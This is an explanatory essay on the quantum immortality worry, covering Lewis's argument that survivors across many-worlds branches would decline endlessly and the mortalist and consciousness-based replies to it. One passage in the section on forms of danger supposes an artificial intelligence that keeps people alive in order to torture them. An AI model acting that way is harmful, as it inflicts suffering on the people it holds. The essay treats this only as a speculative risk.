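# Quantum immortality hell: the worry that big-world survival means endless suffering

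## Why living on in some branch might mean suffering without end

Quantum torment is the predicted fate of a person who keeps coming close to death and never dies. If reality contains enough versions of everyone, some version of a dying person always lives on. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 2001 that most of those survivors would be injured, ill and alone. The argument combines physics with a view about what people should expect for themselves and a guess about what narrow escapes from death are usually like.

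### Branches, copies and measure

According to quantum mechanics, a radioactive atom may have an even chance of decaying within the hour. On the textbook account, only one of the two outcomes happens. The physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that both do. In this many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in its own branch. Anyone watching the atom also divides, and one version of the watcher sees a decay while another sees none.

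A branch's weight, or measure, equals the ordinary probability of its outcome, so a one-in-a-thousand event certainly happens, but only in branches whose measures add up to 0.001. *Forever and Again* (Turchin 2018), a paper on what this kind of immortality would mean in practice, describes measure as something like an "amount of existence". A person who survives with a measure of 1 percent certainly leaves a survivor, whereas an ordinary 1 percent chance of survival would probably leave none.

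Copies of a person could also exist without quantum branching. A human brain has about 5 × 10²⁶ atoms and, as far as physicists can tell, a finite number of possible states. A big world is a universe so large or varied that the same arrangements of atoms recur, so exact copies of each person exist elsewhere in it. Turchin cites an estimate by the cosmologist Max Tegmark that the distance in metres to the nearest exact copy is roughly a 1 followed by 10²⁹ zeros. Some of those copies share a person's whole history up to the moment of death but then survive because of some difference in their surroundings.

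Quantum immortality is the claim that a person should expect never to stop having experiences, because some branch always contains a survivor. Turchin's wider term, multiverse immortality, also covers survival through distant copies and through a universe that lasts long enough for the same life to recur with a different ending.

Turchin divides experience into observer-moments, the shortest units of a person's experience, each a small fraction of a second long. O(I, t) is the observer-moment that person I has at time t. Immortality then means that for every O(I, t) there is at least one O(I, t+1). No observer-moment is the last, so from the inside the person never dies. This definition requires only that a next moment exist. That moment may be painful or confused, and the body having it may be a copy very far away. Turchin accepts that most people object to the step from "such a moment exists"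 to "I am immortal", since it requires both a large enough world and a view of personal identity on which a copy's survival counts as one's own.

### An event that kills at once

In the standard thought experiment, a single quantum event with even odds decides whether an observer dies, and death would come too fast for the observer to notice. On the many-worlds interpretation, both outcomes happen in separate branches, and the observer is alive in only one of them.

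Beforehand, the observer would ordinarily expect a 50 percent chance of death. But she might instead count only the futures in which she is still alive and conscious. This is called conditioning on survival, and it leaves only one future, which therefore gets a probability of 1. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, a philosophical paper on the dispute, traces this reasoning to the physicist Euan Squires, among others. If the danger recurs n times, the measure of the branches with a survivor is (1/2)ⁿ, about one in a thousand after ten rounds and one in a million after twenty. On the many-worlds interpretation there is still always a survivor in some branch, whereas in a single world there would almost certainly be none.

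This thought experiment is known in the literature as "quantum suicide". Turchin considers the name inappropriate and even irresponsible, insists that the idea is not an argument for suicide, and urges readers who are considering suicide to seek professional help.

The reasoning applies even to dangers that nobody chooses. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* gives the example of vacuum decay. Physicists have known since at least the 1970s that empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a random quantum fluctuation could start a bubble of lower-energy space. The bubble would spread at the speed of light, so nobody would see it coming, and it would almost certainly destroy all life in its path. Someone who conditions on survival would expect never to meet such a bubble, however often one formed.

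There is no torment in this case because the bubble, unlike most causes of death, leaves people either dead or as healthy as they were before.

### Lewis's terrifying corollary

Lewis gave his lecture, "How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?", at the Australian National University on 27 June 2001. He had published nothing on the subject before, as Papineau (2004), in *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat*, noted in a reply to it, and he died less than four months later. The *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* printed the lecture in 2004. (The cat is Erwin Schrödinger's, from the famous thought experiment in which an animal in a box is both alive and dead until someone looks.)

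On Lewis's account, to expect something is to expect an experience. *Expecting Immortality* (2007), a blog post on the lecture, quotes him as saying that being dead should never be expected "because there is no such experience". So when a person divides into one version who lives and another who dies at once, all of the person's expectation goes to the one who lives. The post raises the possibility of a negative expectation, in the sense of not positively expecting any further experience. Lewis's argument has to rule this out, because a person who can expect nothing further can expect to die.

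The argument then extends from the laboratory to ordinary life, because hearts, blood clots and falling masonry are all made of particles that obey quantum mechanics. However grave the illness or accident, there is some outcome, perhaps a very improbable one, in which the person survives, and on the many-worlds interpretation that outcome occurs in some branch. Turchin also sees no reason to treat ordinary causes of death differently from the idealised laboratory case, but adds that slower dying leaves more room for survival in an injured state.

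That extra room makes immortality something to fear. Suppose a person faces a grave danger and dies in branches with a total measure of 0.80, survives with a lasting injury in branches with a measure of 0.18, and escapes unharmed in the remaining 0.02. Across all branches, injury is fairly unlikely. Conditioning on survival removes the 0.80 and rescales the rest, so the person should now be 90 percent confident of injury and only 10 percent confident of escaping unharmed. After three such dangers at the same odds, one survivor in a thousand, by measure, is still unharmed. Someone who conditions on survival ignores the fact that the branches with any survivor have shrunk to 0.008 of the original measure.

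Everyone faces many dangers in the long run, and the danger from old age never stops. The survivor should expect what Lewis called "cumulative deterioration that stops just short of death" (quoted in von Fintel 2011, *Many worlds*). Life would go on forever and would soon not be worth living. The forum post *We are immortal in ugly way* loosely reproduces Lewis's list of what a person stands to lose: loved ones, sight, limbs, mental powers and health. The survivor would be lonely because the flukes that keep one person alive in a branch will seldom have saved anyone else.

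Aranyosi (2012), in *Should we fear quantum torment?*, calls this the "terrifying corollary" of the immortality argument and names it "eternal quantum torment", though he goes on to argue for a much more reassuring conclusion. "Corollary" is a little too strong, because the physics implies only that some branch always contains a survivor, setting aside some details. The claim that the survivor is in a terrible state is an empirical one about injury and recovery, and it is false if bodies heal, or medicine improves, faster than the damage arrives. My figures above assumed that injuries last.

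Lewis did not think that any of this was going to happen. He rejected the many-worlds interpretation because, as Papineau reports the objection, it has trouble explaining probability. If every outcome occurs, it is hard to see what could make one more likely than another. Lewis leaned towards a theory in which quantum states collapse spontaneously, leaving only one outcome. Papineau found the objection weak and thought that the many-worlds interpretation handles probability rather better than its rivals.

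That dispute is separate from whether the theory is frightening. Von Fintel passes on a report by the science writer Colin Bruce, who heard from people who had worked with Lewis that the idea terrified him. This is hearsay, and even if it is accurate, it is evidence about Lewis's state of mind, not about physics. Horror at the consequences of the many-worlds interpretation is a reason to hope it is false, but not a reason to think so, as a muddle over probability would be.

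### The worry reaches LessWrong

Furcas (2012) posted *If MWI is correct, should we expect to experience Quantum Torment?* on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality, on 10 November 2012. Furcas reasoned that a conscious being should always expect a next moment in at least one branch, and asked whether everyone should therefore expect to spend a very long time, perhaps for ever, in constant degradation and suffering.

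An exchange in the comments improved the argument. A user called tim asked why it singles out the unpleasant branches. Some version of a person enjoying a hot shower also goes on enjoying it indefinitely, so the same reasoning should equally predict endless pleasure. Furcas replied that the person in the shower has a next moment whether or not the shower continues, and will most likely step out and get dressed. A dying person has a next moment only if they stay alive, and since each state of a body causes the next, staying alive most likely means still being close to death. This selection effect applies only when the alternative is having no experience at all, and people who reach that point are usually already in poor condition.

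Furcas also expected to die, in the way a person expects not to win the lottery, while expecting to experience dying over thousands of years. Furcas saw no contradiction, because the first expectation is a forecast about all the branches and the second is about what the person will experience. Much of the later dispute is about whether the second kind of expectation means anything beyond the first.

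Turchin later posted a map of the idea on the same site, under the name "big world immortality", and wrote that in most of the surviving branches a person would be very old and ill. In 2019 another user, Zohar, quoted the passage on inescapable suffering from Turchin's article and anxiously asked whether anyone considered such scenarios plausible.

### The forms the danger could take

Lewis described a steady decline. Turchin adds several other possibilities, most of which depend on an effect that the writer Paul Almond called low measure marginalization. As the ordinary ways of staying alive become very improbable, strange ways make up a growing share of the branches in which a person survives. Suppose the measure of the branches in which a patient survives but stays ill halves every year, while some bizarre form of survival has a fixed measure of one in a trillion. After forty years the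 two measures are about equal. After a hundred years, the measure of the bizarre form is about 10¹⁸ times larger, and someone who conditions on survival should expect to survive almost only in that form.

The most general danger on Turchin's list is that death would no longer be an escape. A person in unbearable pain could not count on it ending, and even euthanasia would always fail from the patient's point of view. This need not mean one unbroken, infinitely long life, since Turchin allows for lost memories and for experience starting over. He also mentions being buried alive, which is very rare but could account for a significant share of the ways of surviving when survival is otherwise unlikely.

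A long illness without recovery is closest to what Lewis had in mind. Cancer, whole-body paralysis, depression and locked-in syndrome (in which a person is awake but almost unable to move) can all last a long time without ending consciousness. But Turchin doubts that anyone would stay in such a state for thousands of years. Long before then, stranger forms of survival would become more likely: aliens arriving with a cure, waking up to find that the world was a simulation, or resurrection by a superintelligent machine. He thinks advancing medicine makes the bad outcomes less likely for people alive now, and he uses the phrase "personal hell" for everyone only about a world with no high-tech escape in sight.

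Experience might also loop. The definition of immortality requires a next observer-moment but doesn't require it to lie in the future, so a dying mind with no later state to pass into might return to a similar state from a few seconds before, over and over. Turchin thinks this could happen only in a very narrow state of consciousness, with memory and the sense of time both damaged. It is also unclear whether a thousand identical passes would involve more suffering than one, since each would contain the same few seconds with no memory of the one before.

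A stable but improbable world would be worse, because the suffering there would last much longer. Turchin gives the example of an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a character is locked in a simulated room for what feels like 30 million years. Such a situation is very unlikely to arise, but once it has, it can continue without the new luck that a failing body needs every day.

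The last case is an artificial intelligence that keeps people alive in order to torture them. Turchin gives such a world a low probability to begin with, but suggests that it could be one of the likelier ways for anyone to survive almost for ever in human form. Turchin concludes that multiverse immortality raises the risk, from the individual's point of view, of suffering at the hands of AI. But marginalization favours any outcome that lasts, good or bad, so the same reasoning applies equally to a benevolent AI that resurrects the dead. Whether a survivor should expect rescue or torture depends on how the measure divides between the two, and Turchin's list of dangers gives no figure for either.

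Turchin calls this prospect an s-risk. He takes the term from Max Daniel, who used it in 2017 for risks that could cause astronomical amounts of suffering, far more than Earth has known in its whole history. People usually apply it to futures with enormous numbers of victims, but here the scale comes from time. If no sentient being can die and all of them go on ageing, each one faces a possible infinity of suffering, which would exceed the finite amount Earth has seen. This comparison depends on counting every later year in full. If each year counts only in proportion to its measure, and the measure halves annually, eternity adds up to no more than two ordinary years.

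## The reply that a person should still expect to die

A year of suffering counts either in full or only in proportion to its measure, depending on what a person should expect when a few versions of her will live and most will die. In *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* (2025), Mark O'Brien uses "immortalists" for people who condition on survival and "mortalists" for people who refuse to. Most mortalists in this dispute accept the many-worlds interpretation. They agree that somebody survives in some branch, but deny that this gives anyone a reason to expect to survive.

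### What multiverse immortality requires

Turchin sets two conditions. One is that the world must contain, for every situation in which a person dies, a copy who lives through the same moment. This requires a universe that is varied as well as vast, because a vast universe might only repeat the same few events and offer no escape from the worst situations. Turchin imagines a pilot whose spacecraft is falling into the Sun. In a varied enough universe, an alien ship could rescue her or a passing black hole could remove the Sun, though most likely she would wake up and find that she had been dreaming.

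The other condition is that a person treats a copy's survival as her own. Turchin thinks this is a question about how she should act, and that no further fact about the universe would settle it. He compares it to a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a machine scans a traveller on Earth, destroys her and builds an exact duplicate on Mars. He thinks anyone willing to travel that way should also accept survival through distant copies. He admits that, unlike in Parfit's case, the number of surviving copies keeps falling.

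His table combines three views of the world with three views of identity. On the copy-friendly view, two beings with exactly the same mental information are the same person. The causal continuity view requires each mental state to lead to the next, so a copy in a distant region of space would not be the same person. Open individualism holds that all minds are ultimately one.

| Is multiverse immortality true if... | Many-worlds is correct | The universe is a big world | Only the visible universe exists |
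|---|---|---|---|
| identity is information (copy-friendly) | Yes | Yes | No |
| identity needs causal continuity | Yes | No | No |
| all minds are one (open individualism) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Six of the nine cells in the table support big-world survival. Turchin calls the numerical estimates arbitrary and suggests a middling credence of 0.5. Even that may be too high for the frightening version of the idea, because three of the six cells come from open individualism, on which the survival of any mind is enough. If a person is identical with everybody, a healthy stranger's next moment is also hers, so she has no special reason to expect the future of a patient who cannot die. Without that row, three of the remaining six cells support survival. Counting cells is also a fair way to estimate a probability only if the cells are equally likely and mutually exclusive, and they may not be exclusive,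 since space could both be enormous and branch.

### Whether every death has a survivor

In the thread that Furcas started in 2012, a user called pragmatist doubted the condition about the world, arguing that branching happens only when a process magnifies a microscopic superposition (a particle in two states at once) to the scale of everyday objects. Not every physical process does this, so some deaths might have no surviving branch. The_Duck replied that essentially all processes involving large objects do it, so worlds are constantly dividing into vast numbers of slightly different ones. On this view, if a bus runs someone over, the bus is late in another world that split from this one a year ago.

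The_Duck's picture of constant branching is more usual, but the late bus is a poor example for an immortalist who thinks identity needs causal continuity. The person in that world has already lived a different year. To survive, someone who can see the bus coming needs a branch that splits off after that moment. Another user, Armok_GoB, came closer with a branch that split off only thirty seconds ago, in which the bus explodes because of proton decay, though its measure would be extremely small.

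Mortalists can accept that a surviving branch exists. Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, set out to debunk the whole idea, yet he accepts that a person will in general survive any given danger in some branch of small amplitude. A user called wedrifid took the same position in the thread. A branch's measure is the square of its amplitude, and after a hundred rounds at even odds the survivor's measure is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Wedrifid considered it a mistake to think of this as close to immortality when the person is "almost entirely dead".

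Years later a user called TAG objected that a world of low measure may seem fully real to the people in it. That is true, but it doesn't follow that a person should expect to survive in such a world. A lottery winner's prize is fully real too, and that doesn't mean ticket holders should expect to win.

### The box with the cat

Papineau's *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat* (2003) answers a version of the immortalist argument by Peter J. Lewis (not David Lewis). Peter Lewis imagines an invitation to join the cat in its box for an hour, with a 50 percent chance that an atom will decay and fill the box with poison. Anyone who refuses runs a significant risk of a punishment that is pretty bad but not deadly. He argued that a believer in many minds, a close relative of the many-worlds interpretation, ought to get in, because her only successor is certain to come out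 unharmed.

According to Papineau, this conclusion depends on which of two rules she follows:

- **Rule I:** weigh the good and bad results for one's successors by their probability.
- **Rule II:** weigh good and bad outcomes by their probability, whether or not there is a successor to experience them.

Suppose coming out unharmed is worth 0 and dying is worth −100. Refusing brings a 40 percent chance of a punishment worth −10, so it is worth −4 on average. Under rule I, getting in the box is worth 0, which is more than −4, so she should get in. Under rule II, getting in is worth −50, so she should stay out. When no outcome is fatal, the two rules always agree. Papineau considers three reasons for preferring rule I and rejects all three.

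Papineau rejects the idea that decisions can ignore death because only experiences have value. He argues that people can reasonably care about things that nobody will experience, such as whether a secret garden goes on flourishing after its owner dies. Even if death has no value in itself, it is worth less than a future full of good experiences, and decisions depend on such comparisons. Ignoring outcomes without experiences would also make death harmless in a single world, where nobody experiences being dead either. Papineau suspects that the idea he rejects lay behind David Lewis's view of expectation.

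Peter Lewis argued from the probabilities. The person who climbs out of the box will be certain of having survived, and Lewis assigned the same certainty to the person about to climb in. Papineau calls this premature renormalisation. When she decides, the probability of survival relative to her branch is 50 percent, and she should use that figure. Her successor's certainty is relative to a narrower branch that she has not yet reached.

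There may also be no branch in which she dies. On some versions of the many-minds theory, reality divides into definite branches only where a mind experiences them. Papineau accepts that rule II would then lead to the same choice as rule I. But Peter Lewis meant his argument to cover theories in which branches form independently of minds. Oddly, this view would also give her reason to fear the box, since other people's minds could sustain a branch in which she had died, but no reason to fear something that would probably destroy all sentient life.

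Mallah reaches the same conclusion by imagining a gamble whose losers die over several minutes instead of at once. During those minutes, some copies are unharmed and others are dying, and taking part was obviously a bad idea. After the losers die, the survivors are physically identical to the survivors of a gamble that kills at once. They gain nothing from the other deaths, so faster deaths cannot make a bad gamble safe. This seems to me the most persuasive mortalist argument, because it needs no special theory of probability.

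Other defenders of many-worlds agree. As O'Brien reports, the physicist Sean Carroll argues that the branches where a person dies are as much a part of her future as the rest, and that a survivor's good luck does not compensate the versions who die. The philosopher David Wallace endorses Papineau's argument but does not claim to have a conclusive case. In his 2004 reply to David Lewis, Papineau objected that immortalists give no good reason for modifying the rule that expectations should follow measure.

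### Adding up the suffering

Suppose a patient has a one-half chance of surviving each year and suffers one unit in every year she survives. Weighted by measure, her suffering comes to

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1.

Conditioning on survival removes the weights, so the total becomes 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which is ten units after ten years and grows without limit. The weighted total after ten years is 0.999. (The earlier limit of two years also counted the present year in full.)

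Turchin's label of s-risk applies only to suffering that vastly exceeds everything Earth has seen so far. If eight billion people all faced the patient's odds, the weighted total would be eight billion units. That would not vastly exceed the suffering of all the people and animals that have already died painfully. Someone who believed in a single world would forecast the same total, on average. For a mortalist, then, many-worlds adds nothing to the ordinary suffering of dying, and the label is wrong. It fits only if each person should expect the unweighted total.

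The sum is finite only if the chance of survival keeps falling fast enough. If the chance of being alive after n years were 1/(n + 1), it would fall towards zero, but the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... would still grow without limit. A stable simulation that kept someone in pain for ever, with a fixed measure of one in a trillion, would add one year to the sum every trillion years, endlessly. Mortalists can therefore dismiss the lingering patient much more easily than the prisoner in a simulated room. The same difficulty arises in a single world, where a one-in-a-trillion chance of endless torture also has an infinite expected total.

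### What will happen and where one will find oneself

O'Brien thinks that mortalists confuse two questions that someone facing a deadly quantum event can ask. The first is what will happen, and the measures of the branches give the answer. The second is in which future she will find herself, meaning what her successors will experience, given that she will have some. O'Brien compares the second question to wondering what sort of home one could give a child. A person's income in futures where they stay childless is irrelevant, so they leave those futures out instead of counting them as zero. In the same way, an immortalist can accept the standard quantum probabilities and still leave out the branches where she is dead.

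O'Brien also narrows rule I to cover only the value a person gets from her own experiences. That person can then weigh what happens to her garden or her grieving family across all the branches. This answers Papineau's example, but not his point that a future without experiences is worse for her than one with good experiences.

O'Brien argues that anyone who calls the immortalist mistaken has to make a further assumption, about either identity or value. The assumption about identity is that two people existed all along, alike in every respect until their branches diverged. Before the event, each could wonder which of the two she was, and the 50 percent would measure her real ignorance of the answer. This was David Lewis's own theory of personal identity. It requires a fact about who someone is beyond all the physical and psychological facts, and Carroll denies that such facts exist.

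Alternatively, one could hold that it is irrational to care only about the branches in which one exists. O'Brien considers this added assumption a drawback because much of the appeal of many-worlds lies in how little it assumes. Wallace has derived the ordinary quantum probabilities from rules of rational choice, but in O'Brien's view the derivation cannot settle whether such caring is irrational, because it takes as given which outcomes the agent cares about.

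Mallah avoids both assumptions. He says that no set of preferences is correct or incorrect, and appeals to what people already want. He asks them, for example, whether they would rather relive the same moments of their lives or die. In each of his many discussions with believers, he concluded that they wanted more measure and had failed to see that they would lose it. This is only his impression of his opponents, but if it is right, they are making a mistake by their own standards, and the mortalist can point it out without a general theory of value.

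If there is no fact of the matter, O'Brien would choose the attitude that people could live with. He imagines physicists discovering that the world's fusion reactors should have destroyed it through vacuum decay many times in the past twenty years. People are terrified at first, but the terror fades as everyday life goes on, and after some decades most of them are immortalists. However, only survivors are around to be calm. O'Brien acknowledges that nearly all the successors of the original population are dead, and that the survivors may be biased towards assuming that things will stay normal. He still takes their calm as a sign of what people really value, though it could equally show that people get used to danger.

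His defence also covers only idealised cases, such as vacuum decay, in which death comes at the same instant as the branching. Most illnesses do not kill this way. Lewis's fear was about slow and partial deaths, so an immortalist who wants to defend that fear needs a further argument.

### Regaining measure by forgetting

Turchin questions whether a dying person's measure keeps falling. Two women in different parts of a big world might have memories that differ only in the colour of their first cup, green for one and yellow for the other. If dementia makes both forget the cup, then on the copy-friendly view they become the same person, with twice the measure either had before. If one of them then dies, the measure only returns to its old level. Dying minds generally become simpler, so Turchin expects them to merge with more and more other minds.

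Each forgotten bit doubles the measure, so forgetting 1,000 bits multiplies it by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, enough to make up for a thousand dangers that each have a 50% chance of killing the person. But then anyone who valued measure could keep increasing their share of the universe by hitting their head with a stone to forget more. Turchin calls this obviously absurd. He blames multiplying value by measure, and concludes that mortalists who reject quantum immortality on that basis may be committed to an even stranger view.

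They can avoid this by adding up experiences instead of tracking the measure of "me". Before the women forget the cup, there are two of them, each with a measure of 1. Afterwards, one description fits both and has a measure of 2. If each suffers one unit a year, the total is two units both before and after they forget, and one woman's death still halves it. Forgetting changes how many minds count as the same person, but it doesn't create new experience or bring back any that death removed. Turchin limits the argument to distant copies and says it is unclear whether quantum branches merge in this way.

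### The evidence of our own age

In the same 2012 thread, the user Oligopsony pointed out that "you're not in Quantum Hell right now", and took this as evidence against any form of quantum immortality worth worrying about. Mallah had made a fuller version of the argument three years earlier. If people lived for ever at undiminished measure, nearly all of their moments would come after a normal lifespan, so the probability of finding oneself within one would be zero. Since we do find ourselves within one, Mallah concluded that we don't live for ever in this way. Even if people lived only a million years beyond an ordinary eighty, the chance of being in the first eighty would be about 0.00008.

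Tegmark, who popularised the original thought experiment, conceded that if the immortality argument were flawless he should "expect to be the oldest guy on the planet". One objection is that even immortals would start out young, and those who reasoned like Mallah at that age would be wrong. Mallah accepts this but replies that the method would still give the right answer for almost all observations.

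Turchin compares the argument to the Doomsday argument, which predicts that humanity will end fairly soon because otherwise we would be living unusually early in its history. Both arguments treat the present moment as a random draw. Turchin objects that people know where they are in time, so someone who knows that it is Tuesday cannot be a random pick from Monday and Tuesday. But Mallah can reply that a person's age is the evidence, and that the question is how probable that age is under each theory.

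The better answer comes from a point that Mallah concedes. Suppose a person lives eighty years at full measure and her measure then halves every year forever. All the later years together add up to one year at full measure, so her chance of finding herself within the first eighty years is 80/81, or nearly 99 percent. Being forty is almost exactly as likely on this view as it would be if everyone died at eighty, so it is hardly evidence against the view. Mallah says that such a dwindling tail is not immortality in any meaningful sense, but Lewis's argument requires only that at every later date there is a survivor in some branch.

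Mallah's argument is much stronger against the simulated prison, whose fixed measure made the weighted total of suffering infinite. Those infinitely many painful years are also years in which a person might have found herself, so being forty counts heavily against any theory on which people end up there. But this argument works only for those who accept the random draw. Anyone who sides with Turchin about Tuesday needs another reason to think that such prisons don't last forever.

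## The reply that survivors would not suffer for ever

If people should condition on survival after all, whether they have anything to fear depends on what the surviving futures are like, which in turn depends on how people usually die. A laboratory device can kill instantly, but age and illness take months or years, and for most of that time the patient is still aware of something. David Lewis concluded that survivors would become more and more damaged. Tegmark concluded that awareness would fade, so ordinary deaths bring no immortality. Aranyosi concluded that a person should expect either to stay fairly healthy or to spend eternity almost entirely unconscious.

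### Fading away

In his book *Our Mathematical Universe*, Tegmark sets three conditions for the original thought experiment. A quantum event must decide the outcome, since a deterministic device would give the same result in every branch. The observer must die, or at least lose consciousness, before she can become aware of the result. The device must be virtually certain to kill her, not just injure her. Most accidents and diseases fail at least one of these conditions.

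Someone dying of heart failure, for example, may pass through a long series of states, each a little less aware than the last. Tegmark said in an interview for a 2004 book that he could never experience a branch from which he was absent, but could enter one in which he thought more slowly and remembered less, and so gently fade away. The cosmologist Anthony Aguirre similarly argues that if awareness were all or nothing and nobody could expect to lose it, nobody could expect to fall asleep or go under an anaesthetic. He thinks a dying person would more probably slip into a state of dim awareness than stay wide awake by a fluke.

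The gradual fading of awareness is a better argument against endless torment than against immortality. Suppose a dying person's awareness halves every hour and never reaches zero. She always has a next observer-moment, so she meets Turchin's definition of immortality, yet her remaining experience adds up to only two hours at full strength. If a brain has a finite number of states, there must be a faintest state of awareness, and the step from there to nothing is as abrupt as in the laboratory. Someone who conditions on survival would still expect to avoid that step, but by then she would hardly be able to suffer.

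### Counting from the last waking moment

Aranyosi mainly argues that the immortality argument requires consciousness, "not life as such". A branch in which the body lives on in a permanent coma contains no next experience, just like a branch in which the person is dead. So a person should divide her expectations among her futures just before she loses consciousness, whereas Lewis divided them later, just before death.

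In an invented example, a car is speeding towards a pedestrian. It misses her in branches with a total measure of 0.10, injures her but leaves her awake in 0.05, and knocks her out in 0.85. In nearly all the branches where she is knocked out, she dies, and in a few she stays in a coma. If we start from the moment before she dies in hospital, the nearest branches in which she survives leave her almost as badly damaged. But she is unconscious at that moment and experiences nothing. If we start from the moment before the car reaches her, the branches where she is knocked out are excluded, and she should be two-thirds confident that the car will miss her. Aranyosi generalises this into a "comforting corollary" that a person should expect to go on luckily avoiding life-threatening events, and should seldom expect to come very close to death.

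Prince (2012) summarised this argument in a mailing-list post, *QTI and eternal torment*, but doubted the conclusion because a person can lose consciousness through a serious injury and still wake up. Decline would then continue from one injury to the next. On the many-worlds interpretation, almost any coma has some branch in which the patient wakes, so the 0.85 doesn't drop out completely. This changes little in the example, provided that few of the unconscious ever wake.

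Another participant in that discussion, Pierz, raised a more serious objection. A person is alive in every branch until the moment she dies there, even if her death has already become certain. She can't know in advance which branches lead to her death and avoid them, so until that moment she should expect whatever ordinary statistics predict.

Suppose a person falls ill in branches with a measure of 0.9 and stays healthy in the other 0.1. Only one in a thousand of the sick survive, and they are in lasting pain. At the end, the healthy have a measure of 0.1 and the sick survivors 0.0009, so if she conditions on being alive then, she should be 99 percent confident of being healthy. If she instead reasons one step at a time, she should be 90 percent confident of falling ill. Once ill, she leaves out the branches where she dies and becomes certain of lasting pain. The answers differ because the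 two calculations condition on survival at different times.

Aranyosi's rule doesn't help this patient, because she is awake throughout her illness and is already very sick by her last waking moment. The rule is comforting mainly when whatever injures a person also knocks her out.

### Pain in a failing brain

Aranyosi has two further reasons, both about brain damage, for thinking that Lewis exaggerated. One is that "the more damage your brain suffers, the less you are able to suffer." The other is that people who emerge from a coma or a vegetative state have amnesia afterwards, and patients in a minimally conscious state have shown no memory beyond the ability to recall their own names. So in the long run, a badly damaged survivor should expect at most what Aranyosi calls a "Momentary Life", an eternity of unconsciousness broken by extremely brief and possibly painful moments of self-awareness.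 He says that this and the comforting corollary together account for most of the measure, but he doesn't say which is more likely.

Amnesia would keep a survivor from dreading the next painful moment or dwelling on the last one, but it wouldn't make the moment painless. If one painful second came every year, the pain would add up to an hour after 3,600 years. For anyone who ignores measure, the total would still grow without limit, but very slowly, and the life would be very different from the one Lewis feared.

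Turchin replies that the chronic conditions on his list of dangers, such as cancer and locked-in syndrome, leave a person fully conscious. This is a good reply to Aranyosi, since evidence about comas doesn't apply to patients who never enter one. But it doesn't show that such a condition could last for ever, because the brain ages too.

A commenter replying to Zohar's anxious question in 2019 argued that if someone survives only because awareness continues, luck has to preserve only the parts of the brain and body that awareness requires. Everything else would decay as usual. Strokes can destroy brain regions that consciousness doesn't depend on, and people can lose sensation in damaged nerves while remaining awake. The commenter therefore expected the capacity for both physical and emotional pain to fade eventually while awareness continued. The survivor would feel as if she were going under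 an anaesthetic without ever quite losing consciousness.

This reply uses Lewis's own premise against him, because the steady damage that was supposed to make eternity unbearable would also destroy the ability to feel it. But the argument works only if pain depends on circuits that can fail without ending awareness, and it leaves open how long the pain would last before they did. Nerve damage can also cause pain, as it does in many people who have lost a limb. The argument is a reason to think endless agony less likely in a decaying body, but it doesn't apply to someone whose brain is continually repaired.

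### Which survivor is the same person

In *Why We Shouldn't Pity Schrödinger's Kitty*, Lenart (2019) uses a theory of identity to try to remove the miserable survivors. Lenart argues that Lewis's problem is really about individuation, or which of the people in the various branches belong to a single person's life. The solution combines the philosopher Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory with Lewis's own view that a person is spread out in time and has a different part at each moment, much as a road has a different part at each mile.

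*Nozick, Parfit, and Platonic Glasses* (Cooper 2008) explains that, on that theory, a later thing is the same as an earlier one if and only if it is the earlier thing's closest continuer. Closeness depends on several kinds of continuity, each with its own weight. For a ship, physical material and functional structure might count equally. The ship of Theseus then poses a dilemma, because after a crew has replaced every plank and someone has built a second ship from the old ones, each ship is the closer continuer in one respect.

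In the road accident, the unharmed pedestrian is closer in body and mind than the crippled one to the woman who stepped into the road, so on a closest-continuer theory she could count as the same person and the crippled pedestrian as somebody else. Lenart concludes that most people can remove the "infinitesimal expectation" of eternal misery from their histories and "almost certainly have nothing to worry about".

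The expectation is infinitesimal only as a share of all branches, and Lewis's argument excludes those in which the person has died. Also, whichever theory of identity is right, the crippled survivor still exists, remembers stepping into the road, and is in pain. If she is a different person from the pedestrian, the pedestrian has less reason to fear for herself, but anyone who cares about suffering in general has as much reason for concern as before.

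The theory also does not help everyone avoid a bad future, because the closest continuer has to be someone who actually exists later. If a very old patient is about to die and no branch leads from her present state to good health, her closest continuer is someone almost as ill as she is.

### How soon rescue becomes the likelier path

The strongest reason to doubt that decline would go on for ever is that a single improbable rescue eventually becomes more likely than a long run of narrow escapes, an effect called low measure marginalization.

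Suppose, for example, that a damaged patient has a 1 percent chance of surviving each year in the same state, and that another path, with a measure of one in a billion, leads to lasting safety. After n years, the measure of the damaged branches is 0.01ⁿ. After four years this is one in a hundred million, so damaged survivors still outnumber rescued ones by ten to one, by measure. After five years it is one in ten billion, and the ratio is reversed. After ten years there are a hundred billion rescued survivors for every damaged one.

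The wait is longer for patients who are more likely to survive each year. With the rescue path still at one in a billion, the invented figures come out as follows:

| Yearly chance of surviving while still ill | Years until the rescued outnumber the ill |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 30 |
| 90% | about 200 |
| 99% | about 2,060 |

Turchin gives centenarians a median life expectancy of about one year, so 50 percent is roughly right for them. The longest waits are unrealistic for a human body, whose chances get worse with age. The table also shows that the argument is weakest for illnesses that are painful but not very deadly. Survivors are unlikely to decline for ever, but they could well decline for years or decades.

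The forum post *timeless quantum immortality* uses similar reasoning to explain why the world looks normal. The most likely universe in which a person is immortal is one where immortality doesn't require much luck. Another of the replies to Zohar describes someone who must still be alive in a million years. If a train mutilated her and she survived by a miracle, she would need further miracles for every later year in that condition. She would therefore be much more likely to reach that date by a path that needed only one miracle.

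Both arguments start from survival to a distant date, and Pierz's objection applies to them. Suppose patients who are still ill get the one-in-a-billion chance of rescue again every year. A patient who considers only the next year compares a 0.01 chance of surviving while still ill with a one-in-a-billion chance of rescue, so she should think she is ten million times more likely to be still ill than rescued. If she is still ill a year later, the odds are the same, so she should expect to wait about ten million years. But if she conditions on being alive in ten years, she should be 99 percent confident that rescue will come within the first year.

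A patient's forecast for this year should not depend on which later date she happens to think about. Until immortalists say which date to use, conditioning on survival gives no definite answer about how long a slow illness will last. Low measure marginalization answers Lewis only if people may condition on surviving to a distant date.

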